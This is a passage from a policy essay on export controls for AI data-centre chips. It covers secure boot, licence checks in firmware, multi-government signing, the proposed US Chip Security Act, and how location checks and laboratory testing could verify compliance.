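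GPLv3 makes an exception for software that nobody can change, such as code in a ROM. Stallman applies the same idea in *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?*, where he argues that users must be able to replace any software that someone else can replace. His objection is to unequal control, so an export licence check in firmware that only the vendor can update would violate his principle. A check built permanently into the silicon would satisfy it, even though that check is harder to escape.

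### Why an override would defeat the licence

Schoen's override changes only what a computer reports about itself. On a chip with Petrie's licensing firmware, it would let the owner falsely claim that the minimum firmware version had risen or that stockpiled licences had been used up. Altered firmware would still fail the signature check. The equivalent override for secure boot would let someone at the machine approve their own firmware, as many PCs already allow. That person could then delete the licence check.

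Physical presence can't be the test for an exported chip, because a smuggler would have the chip. Giving each lawful buyer a secret password wouldn't help much either, since the buyer of record may be the smuggler. CNAS describes a case involving 2,400 AI chips in which the smuggler set up a Malaysian shell company, ordered through a reseller, and installed the chips in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. Under a password scheme, the shell company would have received the password as the buyer.

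Owners might keep a limited override under mandatory secure boot. A chip could run its owner's firmware at a small fraction of its normal speed, which would be enough for an engineer to study the code or test a repair. The speed limit would have to be built into circuits that the firmware can't alter, as it would for a chip in debug mode.

### Signed firmware and the Nouveau driver

Owners of Nvidia graphics cards have faced a version of this problem since 2014. Nouveau is a free Linux driver that volunteers wrote, largely by reverse-engineering Nvidia's hardware. Its developers could once write their own firmware for the small processors on the card. Starting with its second-generation Maxwell cards, Nvidia made some of those processors accept only firmware it had signed. Nouveau's developers then had to wait for Nvidia to release signed firmware, and the firmware they got did not let them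 raise the card's clock speed. Owners who chose Nouveau could still run any program they liked, but the card stayed near its slow startup speed.

In May 2022, Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs in the operating system's core, for cards from the Turing generation onwards. By then it had moved much of the driver's work into the resource manager on the GSP, which stayed closed and signed. Nvidia also let Linux distributors ship the GSP firmware file. With Linux 6.7, released in January 2024, Nouveau could load that file and run Turing and later cards at full clock speed, more than five years after the first Turing cards went on sale. Maxwell cards, which have no GSP, did not benefit.

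Nouveau regained its speed by using Nvidia's firmware. Owners can now read and rewrite more of the driver than before, but they still can't replace the code that controls the chip. This suits a licence scheme fairly well, because if the check is in the GSP or below it, someone who rewrites the open driver can stop it from delivering a licence but can't remove the need for one.

The case also shows how much a signature requirement can restrict people who have done nothing wrong. What Nouveau's users could do with their own cards depended on which files Nvidia chose to release. Nvidia was free to relax its policy, and eventually did in part, but a vendor bound by an export rule could not give out a signing key, even in response to a reasonable request.

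### Running programs and replacing firmware

A chip can give its owner the freedom to run any program without the freedom to replace the firmware, or vice versa. People who complain about locked hardware often confuse these two freedoms, but Stallman lists them separately and calls the first "neutrality towards software".

| Design | Can the owner run any program? | Can the owner replace the boot firmware? |
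|---|---|---|
| PC that accepts the owner's keys | Yes | Much of it |
| H100 today | Yes | No |
| Licence check in firmware | Yes, until the licence runs out | No |
| Licence check in separate circuits | Yes, until the licence runs out | Possibly, if the vendor allows it |
| Guarantee processor with rules about workloads | Only programs within the rules | Not the guarantee processor's |

Mandatory secure boot stops owners from replacing the firmware, which H100 owners already appear unable to do. The licence lets owners run programs only for a limited time, because Petrie's meter stops every program, whatever it does, when the meter reaches zero. A regulator could still influence what people run. Petrie suggests that a licence application might ask about the purpose of the work, and the regulator could refuse to renew the licence if it disliked the answer.

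The design in the fourth row, Petrie's embedded off-switches, offers lawful owners the most control. The off-switches don't rely on the firmware, so a vendor could let owners install their own and still enforce the licence. The regulator would no longer get attestation that the chip runs approved firmware. But a government that cares about owners' control has a reason to fund this design besides its better resistance to attack.

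Petrie and colleagues propose another protection, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip without a current licence would be limited to a baseline set of permitted uses, such as working in a small cluster or running programs that authorities had signed as safe. A hospital could keep its image analysis running during a dispute. Smugglers would get the same allowance, though, and could probably make money from small clusters. A mistake in the baseline would also be hard to correct, because an owner who benefited from it could refuse the update.

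### The H20 inquiry and Nvidia's reply

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. CTV News reported that the regulator worried that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

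The regulator's statement, as quoted by TRT World, cited US lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips and US experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technologies were mature. It cited no test of an H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor, and nothing in the statement contradicts that. The inquiry therefore reveals little about the H20, but it is good evidence that a proposal can quickly damage trust in chips that don't implement it.

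MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a longer answer within a week. In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he argued against both secret access and built-in controls that could disable a GPU without its user's knowledge and consent. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He wrote that phone features such as remote wipe were no precedent because they are optional and the user controls them.

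Part of this criticism does not apply to an offline licence. The buyer would know about it from the start, and the chip would need no channel for anyone to monitor or command it. Owners of chips with no internet connection could email the regulator a list of chip identities. But Reber's phone comparison holds, because a licence that the owner could switch off would be useless. Petrie and colleagues themselves call a licence for general use "effectively a remote off-switch".

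Even without a monitoring channel, the regulator would know who held each licensed chip and how often that chip needed a new licence. A chip running all year would use about twenty 18-day licences, so one that needed ten was probably idle half the time. A Chinese cloud company might reasonably object to giving the US government that record of its business, even if no program or customer data ever left the building.

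Nvidia has since moved towards helping with detection. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the company had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but he did not offer to disable chips.

### What the Clipper chip does and doesn't show

Reber's main historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency designed it so that officials could decrypt calls with a stored copy of the chip's key. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the access feature and keep the encryption. Few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that European and Asian firms used the episode to sell alternatives by emphasizing privacy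 and sovereignty.

CNAS answers that well-designed mechanisms need neither secret monitoring nor an insecure backdoor, and contrasts Clipper with Apple's Secure Enclave. This is a good answer on privacy, because a licence check doesn't have to decrypt anything. It is weaker on trust, since Apple's customers accept the Secure Enclave largely because it protects them. With a licence, as with Clipper, customers would be paying for a feature that serves the government.

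Reber also argued that a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers". Petrie's scheme has no stop command to hijack, and a thief with the regulator's private key could mainly forge licences, which keep chips running. To sabotage a chip, the thief would also need access to the victim's machine. Because licence numbers have to keep rising, a forged licence with an enormous number could make the chip refuse every genuine one afterwards. A designer could prevent this by limiting how far the number can jump from one licence to the next.

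Attackers would have more reason to target the regulator's office, since chips everywhere would eventually halt if it stopped issuing licences. Nvidia is therefore right that licensing adds a single point of failure, though Nvidia's signing key is already one.

### Who could refuse a licence

Chips could halt wrongly because a regulator made a clerical error, lost its computers in an attack, or wanted to put pressure on a foreign government. Keeping licences in reserve helps with the first two. An owner with five 18-day licences could keep its chips running for 90 days while someone fixed the problem, provided the chips didn't restart and waste part of a licence. But a smuggler with the same reserve could keep running chips for 90 days after the regulator had caught them.

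Political pressure is harder to prevent. The usual proposal is to divide the signing power among several parties, but the number of signatures affects refusals as well as approvals. Suppose five governments each hold a key:

| Signatures needed | Governments needed to approve a chip | Governments needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

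Petrie's two-thirds rule, which he suggested as a defence against stolen keys, would require four signatures out of five. That would make forgery difficult, but any two governments could shut an owner down by refusing to sign. Requiring only one signature out of five would best protect owners against wrongful shutdown, but it would also make it easiest for smugglers to find a lenient government.

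Petrie and colleagues discuss both kinds of rule, mainly for agreements between states, where shared control makes sense. They concede that a worldwide system of control over computing would have "significant potential for abuse" and want several major states to approve its rules. Under a treaty, a majority rule would keep any one member from switching off another's chips.

A national export control is different, because the United States would want to refuse licences on its own authority. Its signature would then be compulsory, and requiring more signatures would only give other governments a veto too. Clipper had a similar defect, because the two agencies that were to hold parts of each key both belonged to the US government, so splitting the keys did not reassure foreign customers. Shared keys protect a buyer worried about the US government only if that government gives up its veto.

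In Petrie's 2024 design, control over signing firmware would have to be shared in the same way, because whoever signs the firmware can replace the regulators' public keys. An owner could decline a suspicious update, unless the licence required current firmware.

### What inspection can settle

A vendor can address the fear of hidden functions better by publishing its code than by denying they exist. If it releases the source and the exact tools it used, outsiders can build the firmware themselves and compare the result with the signed file. Petrie and colleagues want their guarantee processor to be fully open, and they urge companies to publish the code for existing modules such as Nvidia's GSP.

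Circuits and boot ROMs are harder to check. Schoen pointed out in 2003 that security hardware could leak secrets through undetectable channels, including attestation certificates. A government could afford to take apart a sample of finished chips, but most buyers would have to trust its findings.

Lawful owners who can inspect the firmware can audit it but can't repair it themselves. Someone who found a dangerous bug in open licensing firmware could write a fix and show that it worked, but the vendor would still have to sign it before the chip would run it. Supermicro's customers likewise had to wait for a working fix while the company's patches kept failing.

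### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

The proposals cover only data-centre chips, which removes most of the worry about people's own computers. CSIS notes that the US bill on chip security excludes consumer hardware and does not require kill switches. Several of Reber's examples, such as game consoles and casino machines, would probably fall outside such a rule. However, the rules may later be extended to consumer chips. According to CNAS, the United States began requiring permission to export certain consumer graphics cards in October 2023.

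The limit does not reassure data-centre customers, the buyers who would look for other suppliers. CSIS compares them with Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because of US control through its software. Cost was another reason, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the software mattered. CSIS expects chip companies in Europe and Israel to benefit, but customers will want a chip that nobody can switch off only if it is also fast enough.

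China is the only large test so far, and a messy one. Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm IDC estimates Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 55%, compared with the 95% Nvidia claimed before US sanctions. Huawei has nearly 20%. Fortune (2026) describes a survey of 60 Chinese executives in which respondents were considering several domestic suppliers. The survey's publisher expected Nvidia's share to fall further.

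Distrust of American chips may have contributed, but the US government had also banned Nvidia's best products, and Beijing was pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. Lennart Heim of RAND, quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2025), thought Beijing was using regulatory uncertainty to create a captive market for Huawei while still allowing the H20 purchases it needed. Biden administration officials estimated that losing the H20 would make running advanced models three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Few companies would accept that increase because of a suspicion unless their government pushed them to.

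CNAS makes the opposite prediction about suppliers. It argues that blanket controls already encourage foreign firms to avoid American parts, and that better-targeted controls could slow this. Both predictions are plausible, but for different customers. A buyer benefits from a licensed AI chip if Washington would otherwise refuse it one, while a German company that can already buy the same chip without a licence gains nothing and takes on a new risk that the chip will stop working. If Rohlf is right that every comparable chip needs the mechanism, an effective rule would have to cover the German company too.

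## What an export rule could require and how it could be tested

No US law yet requires exported AI chips to have mandatory secure boot or to run only with a licence. The closest measure in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which is meant to detect smuggled chips, not disable them. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

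The annual defence bill has since incorporated language from the Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The bill was not yet law, but the House could vote as soon as that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). That article describes the part taken from the Act as new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Another part of the bill would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. Here, a licence is a government permit for a company, not a file that a chip checks before it runs.

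### What the Act asks for

Huizenga drafted a full version of the Act in June as an amendment to the defence bill (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The details here come from that draft, and the negotiated wording may differ.

Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad. The mechanism must let someone verify reliably whether the chip has gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Several things would count:

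- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic statements, from a US company or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted server
- any other method that gives Commerce "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), from a group that supports the bill, says the bill requires chip makers to adopt technical security measures. The bill's text is less strict, since an auditor with a list of serial numbers could satisfy it. The bill doesn't mention secure boot, set up an operating licence or require chips to resist tampering, although Commerce may require companies to report signs of tampering.

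The Act in fact moved away from licensing as Congress revised it. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes what appears to be an earlier version, in which officials would have studied mechanisms that slow a chip down or switch it off. Under the June text, nothing in the Act may be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.)

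The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics, claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That overstates the clause, under which the Act merely does not order Commerce to require them. A separate clause preserves the department's other export powers. The Act would not settle whether those powers cover an operating licence, which is a question for lawyers.

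Within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that, Commerce would have to assess possible security improvements, including ways to prevent tampering. It would also have to estimate what it would cost to defeat each method "at-scale", which is the right measure for export control. Commerce could then require the improvements, and would have up to two more years to do so.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, adds these periods together and gets about four years in the worst case, which would mean the end of 2030 if the bill became law this month. She notes that the original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days for the basic mechanisms, while the committee's version allows a year. She also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company that knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman says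 she has no legal background, but these points follow from the bill's wording.

The June text is also weaker than the March version on reporting. The March version required the final rule to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm, but under the June text the rule "may include" that duty. Commerce could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

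### Whether it is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review.

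Foster has an interest in the answer, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Still, his account is consistent with what Nvidia has done. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, the tool that Huang later described to the Senate. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

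The two sides may be answering different questions. A tool that reports on chips whose owners want to monitor them is plainly feasible. It is much less certain that the same tool would report accurately on chips whose owners want to hide them, and the association's word "untested" is fair for that use. The CSET researcher Tavenner interviewed expected leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers, and even imperfect checks could bring both.

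None of this shows that a licence is feasible. Nvidia's reported assurance was about tracking, which doesn't stop a diverted chip from running. Foster told the magazine that he plans a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, verified before a chip could connect. The effect would depend largely on whether "connect" means to the internet, which a smuggler can do without, or to other GPUs, which large training runs require.

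### Location checks also need trustworthy firmware

In the type of location check the Act names, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur. A chip there could not answer a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly, even over a radio link at the speed of light. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer.

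The method fails if the private key leaves the chip. An owner who extracted the key could put a copy in a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. Start-up firmware normally controls access to such keys, so an owner who got past secure boot might be able to copy one or have the chip sign whatever they liked. The regulator would then get false reassurance, which is arguably worse than no answer, because investigators would at least have a reason to visit if a chip didn't respond.

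A secure boot rule could therefore be useful even under a law that only tracks chips. It would also fit the June text fairly well. The text doesn't direct Commerce to order location checks that need physical changes to hardware, but secure boot already exists on chips such as the H100 and doesn't hinder their normal functions. Commerce could probably justify requiring secure boot as a way to protect the location check. An operating licence would need clearer authority from Congress.

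### What a secure boot rule would have to specify

A rule that required only "secure boot" would achieve very little, because a chip can have the feature and still ship with it turned off, accept firmware signed with a developer's test key, or load a five-year-old firmware release. NIST's firmware resiliency guidelines, SP 800-193, are a better starting point. They describe how a device should protect its firmware from unauthorised changes, detect changes that happen anyway, and recover a good copy.

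However, NIST wrote the guidelines to protect a machine's user, and they waive the requirement for signed updates when someone is physically present at the machine. That exception is sensible for an administrator repairing a server, but on an exported chip it would let a smuggler install unsigned firmware, so a rule based on SP 800-193 would have to remove it. The rule would also have to settle matters the guidelines leave to the vendor.

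| Subject | What the rule could require | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuse settings at shipment | Secure boot and rollback protection permanently on; no test keys accepted | Attestation from every chip; a laboratory examines a random sample |
| Debug state | Access closed; any authorised unlock works on only one chip | The laboratory tries to unlock sample chips without permission, and with permission meant for a different chip |
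| Minimum firmware version | Newer than every release that lacks the required check or has a known serious flaw | The laboratory tries to start sample chips with each older signed release |
| Key custody | Two organisations must sign; keys never leave their signing devices | Auditors compare signing records with the list of approved releases |
| Repair procedure | The vendor replaces faulty chips and scraps any it unlocks | Auditors match returned, unlocked and scrapped chips by identity |
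| Patch deadlines | Separate time limits for the vendor to fix a flaw and for owners to install the fix | Outsiders attack the fix; attestation shows whether owners installed it |
| Penalties | Fines for wrong settings and concealed flaws; leniency for prompt reports | Investigators compare the vendor's internal bug reports with what it told the regulator |

Most of the laboratory tests check that a chip refuses something, because a normal start with approved firmware shows very little about whether its boot checks work. The laboratory needs to try loading a firmware file with one bit changed, a file signed with a test key, an old release and, if domestic chips use different firmware, a file made for domestic chips. The chip should reject all of them, including after a failed update has put it into recovery mode.

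The vendor's protection of its signing key is the hardest item to test because nothing on the chip shows how carefully the key is guarded. One partial remedy is a permanent public log with the fingerprint of every firmware file the vendor signs. If investigators found a validly signed file that was missing from the log, they would know that a thief or an insider had used the key. Chips that accept the file would remain vulnerable, but the regulator could stop further shipments.

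A patch deadline should start when the vendor learns of a flaw, not when it publishes a fix. A vendor exporting 10,000 chips a week would ship nearly 130,000 more flawed chips during a 90-day delay. Updates can't fix a flaw in the boot ROM, so the rule would have to order the vendor to stop exporting chips until it had changed the silicon. Outsiders should also test each fix, since Supermicro took three rounds to repair its signature check.

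Owners need a separate deadline for installing updates. Where chips need a licence to run, the regulator can enforce this deadline by refusing to renew the licence until the owner has updated. Under a tracking law, the regulator couldn't do this and would have to rely on fines or the threat of refusing future exports.

The June text would treat a violation as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. For 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, that is $600 million. A fine that large would make vendors take the rule seriously, but it could also tempt managers to hide a bug that an engineer had found. It makes more sense to punish concealment heavily and treat honestly reported flaws leniently, especially as a smuggler beyond the reach of US courts won't pay any fine. The June text exempts companies that only manufacture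 chips, so the company that designed the chips would be mainly responsible for a factory's mistakes.

### Checking every chip, or a sample

Attestation is the cheapest test and the only practical way to check every chip repeatedly after export. A regulator relying on it would need the vendor to disclose which fuses and settings the attestation report covers, which Nvidia has not published for the H100. The regulator would also need another test to catch forged reports.

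Inspecting a random sample of chips gives independent evidence. If a fraction *p* of the chips are faulty, the chance that a sample of *n* misses all of them is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty chip, a laboratory has to examine 299 chips if 1% are faulty, or 2,995 if 0.1% are. These numbers barely change with the size of the shipment, so sampling costs a smaller share of a large shipment's value. Destroying 299 chips at $30,000 each would cost about $9 million, or 0.3% of the value of a shipment of 100,000.

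Most checks on settings don't destroy the chip, so a laboratory could run them on the larger sample and use destructive examination only to look for signs of sabotage in manufacturing. The regulator has to choose the chips itself, because a vendor or buyer could hold back any that would fail.

A flaw in the boot ROM is present on every chip of the model, so a laboratory can find it by examining one chip for long enough, without inspecting another 2,994.

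### Paying people to break the chip

To find such flaws, a regulator needs skilled people to attack the chip, ideally before mass production, while the vendor can still change the boot ROM. The testers should have the source code. Most chips will fail eventually, so a pass or fail result would be less informative than an estimate of what it would cost to defeat the protection at scale, which is the question in the Act.

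After breaking one chip, a laboratory could attack a fresh batch and record the hours spent and the chips ruined. Suppose it unlocked 12 out of 20. The best estimate of its success rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Under the illustrative prices used earlier for physical attacks, an attack could become profitable at a success rate somewhere above 64%, so the result would not show whether this one was profitable. With 120 successes out of 200, the range would narrow to about 53% to 67%, but the chips alone would cost $6 million. Small tests are more useful when the success rate is very high or very low. For example, if the laboratory unlocked all 20 chips in an afternoon, no further testing would be needed.

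Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, can continue after the chip goes on sale. The rewards would have to be much higher than usual. Baker and colleagues found that chip companies rarely offered more than $100,000. If unlocking a chip added $20,000 to its value, a flaw that unlocked 10,000 chips would be worth $200 million to a smuggler, 2,000 times a $100,000 reward. A vendor could not match that, but many researchers would accept far less for legal work. A $5 million reward would be under 2% of the $300 million price of those 10,000 chips.

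An unclaimed reward is only modest evidence of security, because a state laboratory that found a flaw would not report it for $5 million. Bounty hunters should receive production chips rather than engineering samples.

### What a certificate would cover

Certification could make some of these tests a standard requirement for every vendor, but existing schemes don't fit well. For example, the H100's FIPS 140-3 certificate doesn't show whether an owner could run the chip without a licence.

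These certificates also apply to particular versions of the hardware and firmware, while patches keep changing the firmware. A rule that required both certified firmware and quick fixes could be impossible for a vendor to follow. The rule could instead require thorough certification of the boot ROM and security circuits, which can't change after manufacture, and a faster review for firmware updates. That review would still have to include the refusal tests, or a rushed patch could undo what the full certification had established.

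### A laboratory already on the export route

Under the policy that reopened H200 sales to China in January 2026, a US laboratory tests the chips before export to confirm their technical capabilities. This testing does not cover boot security, but the laboratory could plausibly check that too, because it has the chips after the factory has set the fuses and before the buyer receives them.

The laboratory could request an attestation report from every H200, record the chip's identity for later licences or location checks, and run the refusal tests on a random sample. At five minutes per chip, 50 test stations running around the clock would need about a week for 100,000 chips. The laboratory would not need debug keys for any of this and should not have them, because a theft could compromise the chips.

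The checks could be used to stop a shipment with the wrong settings, but they would come too late to improve the H200's boot ROM or add new circuits. They would also miss most smuggled chips, because smugglers don't declare that the chips are going to China. Chips sold to a Malaysian data centre and later moved to China would not be checked unless the government extended the requirement to exports to Malaysia and other countries with a high risk of diversion. Even then, chips bought in the United States and smuggled out would escape the checks, and the June text excludes chips in the United States from the Act's requirements.
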